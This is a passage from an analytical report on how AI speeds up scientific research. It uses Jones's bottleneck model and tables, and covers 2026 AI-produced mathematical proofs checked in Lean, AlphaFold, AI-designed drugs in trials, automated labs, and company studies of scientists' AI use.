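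| Human tasks that AI takes over | Limit if all machine tasks become perfect | Limit if only half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| 100% | No limit | 36 |

Ordinary equipment barely affects the limit while people still do most of the work, but lowers it greatly once AI does nearly all of it. When 90 per cent of human tasks are automated, slow instruments reduce the limit from 225 to 18.

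Jones uses a tenfold speed-up as his test of whether AI is "transformative", because the industrial revolution raised economic growth by roughly ten to twenty times. By the rule, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the tasks that AI can't do account for no more than 1/√10, or 32 per cent, of today's spending. People now receive 67 per cent of that spending, so they could keep at most 47 per cent of their tasks. However intelligent AI became, it could not produce a tenfold speed-up without taking over the other 53 per cent. That figure assumes that all the machine tasks become perfect. If only half of them do, AI would have to take over 78 per cent of people's tasks.

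Beyond the 53 per cent threshold, a tenfold speed-up no longer requires near-perfect machines. If AI does 60 per cent of human tasks, machines need to be about 100 times as productive as today's, and if it does 80 per cent, only about ten times. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In Jones's model, even these systems wouldn't make research ten times faster if more than half of the human tasks had to happen away from a computer.

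Automation also does little to speed up research if the machines aren't much better than people. If machines do half of all tasks for a third of the budget, and then take over the other half without improving, research becomes fully automated but only 2.25 times as fast. If the machines cost as much per unit of work as people do, full automation doesn't speed up research at all.

All these figures describe the rate of progress when AI first improves, before diminishing returns slow it. A tenfold speed-up is also a demanding test, because a much smaller one would still matter. Jones points out that if AI raised growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards would be about 50 times higher after 150 years, instead of about 15 times.

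### Which fields gain most

In the model, each field has its own limit because fields differ in how much of their work a computer can do. Jones expects the largest gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work.

*AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) divides research into four stages: choosing a question, finding an idea, producing a design and testing it. AI has had its greatest effect on design. In drug discovery, it can screen billions of candidate molecules, but clinical trials still take over ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. In chip design, it arranges circuits in hours instead of months, but engineers still have to decide what the chip should do, and a factory has to make it. Software, by contrast, can be tested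 on a computer, so an AI system can write a program, run it, find the fault and try again thousands of times.

How much AI speeds up a field also depends on how broadly one defines the goal. AlphaFold cut the time needed to find a protein's shape from years of laboratory work to seconds of computing. But finding the shape is only one of many steps in developing a new cancer drug, and Jones thinks AlphaFold has sped up that whole process much less. A claim that AI has made "biology" faster could refer to either goal.

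Oettl's four stages come from joint work with Ajay Agrawal and John McHale, which uses a different formula. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) multiply the productivity of the four stages together, so doubling any one of them doubles research output. Neither their formula nor a geometric mean, where θ is 0, limits the gain from improving a single stage. If AI made the design stage a hundred times more productive, their formula would make research as a whole a hundred times more productive, while a harmonic mean of four initially equal stages would rise by only a third.

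For large improvements, the harmonic mean seems to be the better guide. Some of the quantities that Agrawal and colleagues multiply are probabilities, such as the chance that a team comes up with a good question, and these can't rise above 1. Their account of drug discovery, in which trials remain the obstacle after design gets faster, also fits Jones's formula better than their own.

### Evidence on the bottleneck parameter

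Jones takes his value of θ from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, using differences in who worked together. When a researcher whose papers usually have a large impact writes one with a colleague whose papers usually have little, the joint paper would tend to land halfway between their usual levels if θ were 1, but closer to the colleague's level if θ is −1. They found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field.

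Jones also proposes a thought experiment in which one important research task becomes vastly faster. If progress in the field doesn't explode, θ must be low. He says that inverting the matrix for a single large regression, a standard statistical calculation in economics, would take him a lifetime by hand but takes his computer a minute. Economists spend much of their time analysing data, yet their understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate. Similarly, telescopes and microscopes have extended human eyesight enormously, but astronomers still can't explain dark matter.

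The thought experiment overstates how much work computers saved. Before computers existed, economists chose smaller datasets and simpler methods rather than spend a lifetime on one regression, so calculation took up only a modest share of their effort. Removing that share can't speed up the whole field very much. Progress in economics is also hard to measure, as Jones admits, and computers may have sped it up considerably while its questions became harder. The example is good evidence that research doesn't work like an arithmetic average, but it can't show whether θ is −1 or −0.5.

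That difference matters a good deal. The table repeats two of the calculations for other values of θ, again with a third of spending on machines.

| θ | Speed multiplier if machines become perfect at today's machine tasks | Share of human tasks AI must take over for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.4 | 30% |
| −1 | 2.25 | 53% |
| −2 | 1.8 | 68% |
| −∞ | 1.5 | 85% |

Whichever row is right, perfecting only the tasks machines do gives much less than a tenfold speed-up. Jones's most secure conclusion is therefore that automating more tasks is important. The 53 per cent threshold is much less certain.

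The estimate from people may also be a poor guide to machines. A weak colleague's mistakes can spoil a whole paper, whereas a slow machine may only delay it. Researchers may also choose different projects when they work with a student than with an equal. Jones's extreme cases go far beyond the data, because researchers differ from each other far less than an infinitely good machine would differ from a person. He replies that the same method of analysis applies to people and machines, which is true, but the method could still give a different number for machines.

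Researchers could measure θ for AI directly by varying how much AI help a team gets with each task and recording how the final result changes. Jones suggests building such experiments on tests like PaperBench, in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers. The work is divided into 8,316 tasks that can be marked separately. When PaperBench appeared in 2025, the best system completed 21 per cent of the tasks. Such a score roughly measures the automation share for that kind of research.

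### Ways around the bottlenecks

One reply to Jones is that AI can relieve a bottleneck without doing the slow task itself. If AI chooses experiments well, a laboratory can run fewer of them. The company BenchSci, for example, uses AI to search millions of papers and extract reports of which antibodies work in which experiments, so that biologists can pick suitable ones.

In the model, choosing experiments better has a large effect, and it matters more as the thinking becomes cheaper. If experiments account for a third of today's spending and AI did everything else, the limit would be 9. If better choices then halved the number of experiments behind each discovery, the limit would double to 18.

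Some experiments are done to convince other people, and a good guess can't replace them. A regulator will want a clinical trial even if an AI system predicts with high confidence that a drug works. AI can also add to the experimental work. GNoME, a DeepMind program, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew of, and chemists have to make and test a material before they can use it.

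The model also accounts for money but not waiting time. If a trial has to follow patients for five years, a laboratory with twice the budget can run two trials at once, but each still takes five years. Jones's figures could therefore understate the delay for a single urgent discovery.

Robots could take over some of the physical work. If AI did half of the human tasks and half of the machine tasks perfectly, the limit would be 4. If robots then did the remaining human tasks at a quarter of the cost, the limit would rise to 9. Cockburn and colleagues saw little potential in robotics in 2018, but once AI does most of the thinking, a cheap laboratory robot could speed up research more than a smarter AI system. Robots wouldn't help where research has to wait for natural processes, such as cells dividing in a dish.

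A further objection is that Jones's list of tasks stays the same while AI improves. New tools often replace a whole procedure, including its slowest step. For many proteins, AlphaFold made the laboratory steps of working out the protein's shape unnecessary rather than faster. A limit that Jones calculates from today's tasks may therefore be too low.

But new tools also create work for people. In a discussion that Jones cites, the economist Bronwyn Hall observes that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important work. Checking is likely to be one of the new tasks in AI-assisted research, because a single error can do so much damage. If AI systems could reliably check their own work, they would save researchers much of that effort. In mathematics, a program called Lean can already verify a proof step by step, but biologists have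 no comparable way to check a claim about a living cell.

### The burden of knowledge

Jones's formula gives people a fixed productivity, H, at the tasks they keep. AI could raise H by helping them with what Jones calls the "burden of knowledge". As science advances, any one person can master a smaller share of what is known. In the talk, he quotes Albert Einstein's 1932 complaint that each investigator's work was confined to "a smaller and smaller section" of science.

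Researchers respond by specialising and working in larger teams. The Wright brothers designed an aircraft by themselves, but Jones estimates that designing and making a modern jet engine draws on 30 disciplines at doctoral level. Jones and several colleagues also found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their next paper or patent tends to have. This "pivot penalty" was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

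*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) expresses the burden of knowledge as a formula. If the world has A ideas, one researcher can draw on A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can draw on 100 of 10,000 ideas, or 1 per cent. When the total reaches a million, a researcher can draw on 1,000, or 0.1 per cent.

In the simplest version of their model, this φ equals the φ in the idea production function, which is 1 − β. A tool that helps people find what they need raises φ and so weakens diminishing returns. If the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year and they never duplicate each other's work, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases long-run growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year. The faster growth is permanent, unlike the burst that follows a one-off improvement in machines.

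Language models could help even more than search engines, because they are trained on text from nearly every field. Jones can discuss quantum mechanics with ChatGPT, but cannot easily tell whether its answers are right. The evidence on whether AI broadens research is mixed so far. Agrawal and colleagues cite one large study in which scientists who used AI drew on more diverse earlier work, and another in which AI use was associated with a fall of nearly 5 per cent in the range of topics that scientists studied.

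### Searching for combinations

Many discoveries combine existing ideas in a new way. Someone who knows 20 ideas can form 2^20 combinations, or about a million, and someone who knows 40 can form about a trillion. Most combinations are worthless, and people rely on experience to avoid trying them. Oettl puts the number of molecules that could conceivably be drugs at about 10^60. He expects AI to do best when there are too many possibilities to try them all, success is easy to define, and researchers have plenty of data or can simulate it.

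In their 2019 model, Agrawal and colleagues describe how well researchers search with a number that we can call σ (sigma). If Z is now the number of possible combinations, then:

**discoveries per researcher ∝ (Z^σ − 1) / σ**

As σ approaches 0, the right-hand side approaches the logarithm of Z, so doubling the number of ideas a person knows only doubles their discoveries. If σ is 0.1, going from 20 ideas to 40 multiplies discoveries by five, and going from 40 to 80 multiplies them by 17. A system that has read widely and searches well should therefore gain more than the sum of the two advantages.

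If σ stayed above 0 forever, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. Agrawal and colleagues assume that σ won't stay above 0, reasoning that the number of combinations rises so fast that it must overwhelm any method of search. On that assumption, better AI search speeds up discovery for a time, and then growth returns to its old rate. They give no evidence for the assumption, and say they find it appealing partly because it keeps the model from breaking down.

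AI can also find patterns that people miss. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study in which the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan found that a defendant's photograph strongly predicted whether an American judge would hold the defendant in jail before trial. To learn which features mattered, they used an algorithm to alter the photographs gradually so that release became more likely, then asked people to describe what had changed. People noticed that the faces had become better groomed and fuller. A researcher might have guessed that grooming would matter, but probably not fullness.

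In the study, people had to put the pattern into words, and someone still has to test whether either feature influences judges. Agrawal and colleagues take as a working assumption that human judgment of this kind will remain necessary for at least the next ten years or so. That assumption is risky because AI is improving so quickly.

People who use AI to find ideas and evidence outside their own subject may get more done in the tasks they still do themselves. With perfect machines and no further automation, Jones's speed multiplier of 2.25 rises in direct proportion to people's productivity at those tasks (H). If AI raised that productivity by 50 per cent, the multiplier would be about 3.4.

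## What AI has changed in mathematics, biology and medicine

Jones's model predicts that AI will speed up mathematics far more than drug development. By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science. They could also design drug-like molecules in days, but finding out whether a drug helps patients still took years.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

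On 28 August 2026 OpenAI began training a new model for internal use. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, which carries a million-dollar prize. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

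OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples, where a single case settles the question.

The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost that much, the total was $400,000 to $4 million, excluding the cost of training the model. This is about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress.

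One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Many practical problems, such as planning the best route for a fleet of vans, are too hard to solve exactly, so people settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that for many such problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as finding the exact answer. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls thinking in January 2026 that a proof was 10 to 20 years away.

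On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann thought that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one straight line. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that Alpöge had guided Claude for months, whereas OpenAI had obtained most of its October results from a single prompt.

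Three days later Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in an n-by-n grid, the determinant and the permanent. Both have the same terms, but the permanent adds them all and the determinant subtracts some. A computer can find the determinant in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n, such as n³. Valiant conjectured that no fixed power would be enough for the permanent.

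Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the number of steps that Anthropic proved necessary:

**steps needed for the permanent ≥ exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))**

Here *c* is a positive constant. A fixed power n^k equals exp(k × log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, so no fixed power of n is enough. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, so the number of steps needed could be much higher than the proven minimum.

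Later the same day, OpenAI released its own proof, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. This is a "multiple" of the kind Merton described. If OpenAI would have released its proof that day anyway, Anthropic brought the theorem forward by only a few hours. But people had tried and failed for over 40 years, so the two companies together may have brought it forward by decades. Most of the credit therefore goes to AI research as a whole, and very little to either company.

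### Why cheap checking matters

Mathematicians can check many of these proofs by computer, usually with the program Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

Suppose an AI system proposes 100 proofs, of which nine are right. If a mathematician needs a month to check each one, checking them all takes more than eight years, and few people would bother. If a computer needs an hour for each, it takes about four days. Fast checking therefore makes a system useful even when it is usually wrong. It also makes the system easier to improve, because developers can have it attempt thousands of problems and reinforce whatever led to the proofs that passed.

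The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take someone more than a year and a half to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after one day. Dozens of people ran the code, and several independent checking programs confirmed the result.

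The certificate answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem that mathematicians have in mind?
2. Does the code run?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not a different one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

Answering the first question requires a person who understands the subject. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, so the false version fails because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No one could prove that version, but someone could easily prove a different statement from the one they meant.

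About 45 per cent of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. The day after the release, it withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error.

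Checking a proof can take a lot of computing power. After Anthropic translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory checking it, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. But AI has also made checking much easier for other mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers.

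AI can also find faults in proofs that people write. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

### What became scarce

Mathematicians now have more proofs than they can understand. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the day after OpenAI's release, that almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found that the proof of the conjecture cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied. She said it read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Alpöge released the Riemann proof only as code because the written versions were more than 250,000 pages long.

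Once a theorem has a reliable certificate, other researchers can use it without knowing why it is true. But mathematicians often get more from the method of a proof than from the theorem itself, and they can't apply a method they don't understand. In October, human experts worked through an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and one of them called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

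AI may relieve this shortage too. Gasarch reports that his fellow blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Future AI systems may also be able to build on proofs that no person has read. Human understanding would then limit what people learn but not how fast mathematics advances.

Reviewers are also in short supply. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years. For 2027 the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The public list of submissions has 1,665, despite a new limit of five papers per author. The programme committee has 99 members, so if every paper needs three reviews, each member has to write or arrange about 50. ICLR, a machine learning conference, went from 20,000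 submissions to 60,000 in a year.

This growth is poor evidence of faster discovery. The STOC organisers expect many of the extra papers to be mediocre. They also say that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. A proof is therefore no longer good evidence that its author understood the problem. In response, the 2027 rules require authors to give their names, make their papers public and record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Both authors and reviewers may use language models.

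Choosing problems has become more important as solving them has become easier. Mathematicians had spent decades writing down the conjectures they most wanted to settle, and OpenAI could draw on these. New questions are still needed, and no program can check whether a question is worth asking. Someone also has to decide what to formalise. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support translating mathematics into Lean on a large scale, but warn that doing it badly in a hurry could cause lasting damage.

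Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that mathematical results could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. However, two of the most celebrated results of the autumn are about what computers cannot do efficiently. They may save researchers from looking for efficient methods that don't exist, but they don't provide better ones, so any benefit to patients is likely to be several steps away.

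### What AlphaFold did for biology

AlphaFold has been in wide use for longer than any comparable tool in biology. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can find the shape by growing a crystal of the protein and passing X-rays through it, which may take years. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, which means its predictions were about as accurate as many experiments. By July 2022 DeepMind and its partners had put predictions for more than 200 million proteins in a free database, while laboratories had worked out fewer than 200,000 shapes in the previous half-century.

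AI has mostly solved one problem, predicting the shape of a single protein from its sequence. The predictions are less reliable for flexible parts of a protein, and they usually show only one shape, although many proteins change shape as they work. They also don't show whether blocking the protein would help a patient.

The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, compared researchers who used AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. In results that DeepMind publicised in 2025, the users submitted over 40 per cent more new protein structures found by experiment. Papers that built on AlphaFold were also about twice as likely to be cited in clinical research. AlphaFold makes experiments easier, though it might have been expected to replace them, because a predicted shape helps biologists interpret X-ray data.

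The comparison doesn't prove that AlphaFold caused the whole increase, because ambitious and well-funded laboratories may have adopted it first and might have found more structures anyway. Even if AlphaFold did cause all of it, the increase is tiny compared with the speed-up in predicting shapes, which is roughly what Jones would expect. But the count of experimental structures leaves out whatever biologists learned directly from the predictions, so AlphaFold's full effect is probably larger.

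### Designing a molecule and testing it

General-purpose AI models can now run specialised tools like AlphaFold by themselves. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two Claude models designed small proteins meant to bind to 15 target proteins. Many medicines work by binding to a target. The models chose where on each target the small proteins should attach, generated candidates with existing design programs and selected the most promising, with almost no human help. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and the models succeeded with 14 of the 15 targets.

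In the best set-up, where a model worked on one target at a time, 35 per cent of the designs bound, compared with the usual 10 to 15 per cent. At 12.5 per cent, the middle of that range, a laboratory has to make eight designs for each one that binds. At 35 per cent it has to make about three, so better design saves money and materials. It saves less time, because laboratories test many designs side by side. The models spent 24 or 48 hours on design, and the laboratory work still took weeks.

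In mathematics, by contrast, researchers lose almost nothing when they discard a failed proof. Zitnik (2026) makes this comparison in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* and adds that each biomedical test is only partly informative. If a molecule fails to bind, researchers may not know whether the idea was wrong, the protein misfolded or the measurement was faulty. An AI system therefore also learns more slowly from its mistakes in biomedicine.

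Some laboratory delays have little to do with experiments. Anthropic also gave Claude the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to identify a compound and measure its purity. Claude finished the analyses in 23 and 19 minutes, and its results closely matched the laboratory's. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, although its records show only about two minutes of hands-on processing for each spectrum from one of the instruments. For most of the four days, the sample was waiting for someone to get to it. AI could remove much of this kind of delay.

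### From target to approval

In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long each stage of drug development takes and how many projects get through it. Their estimates start after researchers have chosen a target, usually a protein involved in the disease.

| Stage | Typical length | Projects that succeed | Has AI shortened it? |
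|---|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1 year | 80% | Yes |
| Turn them into promising compounds | 1.5 years | 75% | Yes |
| Improve strength, safety and absorption | 2 years | 85% | Yes |
| Test in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% | A little |
| Phase 1: safety in a small group of people | 1.5 years | 54% | A little |
| Phase 2: first test of whether it works | 2.5 years | 34% | A little |
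| Phase 3: large trials | 2.5 years | 70% | A little |
| Regulator's review and launch | 1.5 years | 91% | A little |

The stages add up to 13.5 years, and only about one project in 24 gets through all of them. Other estimates are longer, and Oettl gives more than ten years for the trials alone. AI has mostly affected the first three stages. If it made those instant, a drug would still take nine years, so development would be 1.5 times as fast. In the later stages, AI can help choose trial sites, find suitable patients and write documents, but it can't shorten the time spent following up patients.

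AI helped choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, began looking for a target in 2019 and had a candidate drug 18 months later. In the table, reaching a candidate drug takes four and a half years, not counting the time spent finding the target.

The first trials in people began less than 30 months after the project started. A phase 2 trial with 71 patients followed, and Insilico and its partners published the results in June 2025. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fallen by 20 millilitres on a placebo. Only 18 patients received the highest dose, so a larger trial could easily produce a different result.

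By then the project was about six years old. If phase 3 had started at once, the remaining stages took the typical four years and nothing went wrong, the drug would reach patients around 2029. The whole project would then have taken ten years instead of 13.5 or more. Designing the molecule three times as fast would have made the project about 1.35 times as fast overall.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

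AI could also help by producing drugs that fail less often. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the molecules from AI-focused biotechnology companies that had finished each trial phase by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, only 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs.

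The difference between the phases makes sense. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body handles it, which AI can learn to predict from data on earlier molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that researchers may not yet understand. The samples are too small to be sure of either rate, and companies may have picked easier targets.

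The phase 1 result would still matter a good deal if it held. With Paul and colleagues' figures for the other stages, the share of drugs entering trials that reach patients would rise from 12 to 19 per cent. Doubling the phase 2 success rate instead would raise it to 23 per cent. Choosing better targets could therefore do more for medicine than designing molecules faster, because it would produce more drugs from the same number of trials.

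Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, has gone further in clinical trials than rentosertib. In December 2025 Takeda reported that the pill had beaten a placebo in two phase 3 trials. Nimbus and Schrödinger, which discovered the drug, relied heavily on physics-based simulations, so how much AI contributed depends on what one counts as AI. Other projects have failed, as drug projects often do. BenevolentAI's eczema drug, for example, proved safe in a phase 2 trial in 2023 but didn't relieve patients' symptoms. By the end of 2025 no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch.

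### Automated laboratories

If AI has made thinking quick but experiments are still slow, the obvious next step is to let AI run the experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a system in which the model GPT-5 chose experiments and Ginkgo's robots carried them out. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein with the contents of broken-up cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40 per cent. People still prepared materials and looked after the equipment.

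This problem suited a robot because the mixtures fit in tiny wells on a plastic plate, each reaction takes only hours, and a machine can measure how much protein each one makes. A laboratory can run thousands of these reactions at once, and the AI system can use the results of each batch to plan the next. Many questions in medicine can't be tested this way, and a result from a plastic well may not hold in a whole body.

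Faster experiments also need reliable checks. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days by mixing and heating powders. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products and that none of the materials was new.

### What this means for all later research

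These cases support the claim that AI advances speed up later discoveries, but by very different amounts in different fields. In mathematics, AI systems have produced whole proofs that people had sought for decades. In drug development, AI saves perhaps three or four years out of 13 or more in the best-documented case. An estimate of an AI advance's value that applies the speedup from mathematics to medicine will therefore be far too high.

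A small speed-up in medicine could still be worth more than a large one in mathematics, since few people need theorems to be proved sooner. If rentosertib works and arrives three years early, it could help thousands of people with a fatal disease. A fair estimate therefore depends on both the size of each field's speed-up and the value of its discoveries.

AI research falls somewhere between these extremes, and its position matters more than that of any other field, because the argument depends on AI advances bringing better AI researchers closer. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything with a definite test, including "make AI better at making AI". Much of AI research resembles mathematics in this respect, because a computer can run and score a new program without waiting for results from patients or cells. But the largest experiments, in which a company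 trains a new leading model, need a lot of time on scarce, expensive chips.

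## What studies of working scientists have measured

Famous proofs and promising drugs are a poor guide to how much AI helps an ordinary scientist, because people mostly write about projects that went well. In autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study of how scientists in general use AI, and Anthropic followed with a randomised trial in December. All three companies sell AI systems to researchers and benefit from favourable results, so it matters who wrote each study and how they chose the scientists.

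### What scientists use AI for

For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) used automatic filters to pick out the scientific work from about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models. They also catalogued more than 2,600 specialised models, such as AlphaFold, and surveyed over 600 scientists. The three lead authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, and several co-authors belong to FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

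*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three authors work for OpenAI, though Liao is a paid contractor and Chatterji also has a post at Duke University. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. One of its lead authors is Benjamin Jones, the economist who developed the bottleneck model.

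Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages in the OpenAI study. Anthropic's users did more data analysis, especially with Claude Code, a coding agent that writes and runs programs by itself. The table compares how researchers divide their research time with how they use the two products. The figures come from *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), 박정환's Korean summary of the Anthropic report.

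| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communicating | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 researchers, who named coming up with ideas and gathering data as the most important uses for AI. Both were among the tasks people used Claude for least. Much data comes from patients, animals or chemicals, and a chatbot can't collect it.

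Computer scientists make up 4.3 per cent of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7 per cent of the Claude Code sessions. Specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2 per cent of researchers but accounted for 15.2 per cent. Chemists and medical researchers used Claude less than expected for their share of researchers. If heavy use means large gains, AI is currently helping AI research more than almost any other field, as the argument about bringing AI researchers closer requires. But session counts are a weak measure of gains, because one session might save a minute and another a week.

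The logs have other limits. To protect privacy, Anthropic's team had a language model sort the sessions. In a test on 5,000 made-up transcripts, it identified the field correctly 83 per cent of the time and the task 69 per cent. Each study also covers only that company's customers. OpenAI sampled people who had signed up for a research plan, and Anthropic sampled people with individual subscriptions, so some of the difference between the two studies may come from who buys which product.

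Chatbot logs also leave out specialised models, which the scientists in Google's survey used about as much as coding assistants. Codreanu and colleagues found little overlap between language models and specialised models. Scientists use language models for code, general analysis and drafting, and specialised models to predict a protein's shape or simulate a material. An advance in general AI may therefore be worth more in a field that already has good specialised tools.

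People still supervise all this work closely. In the OpenAI study, scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of their requests, and they did so more often when the request needed more expertise.

### Hours saved and ideas untested

Scientists in Google's survey reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. Someone who works 45 hours a week could then do the same work in 38 hours, or about 1.18 times as much work in the full 45.

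Checking the AI's output may use up some of that time. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that 89 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of that time on it gains just over five hours and gets 1.13 times as much done. Hall also notes that the survey team recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

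People are also bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with experienced software developers. The developers took about 20 per cent longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but scientists' estimates of how much time they save could still be very inaccurate.

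The survey's findings about bottlenecks don't depend on estimates of hours. About 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, and AI raises the number its scientists come up with from 12 to 20. The laboratory can still test only ten, so it gains only if its scientists can tell which of the 20 are best. AI that predicts which experiments will succeed would then help more than AI that suggests further ideas.

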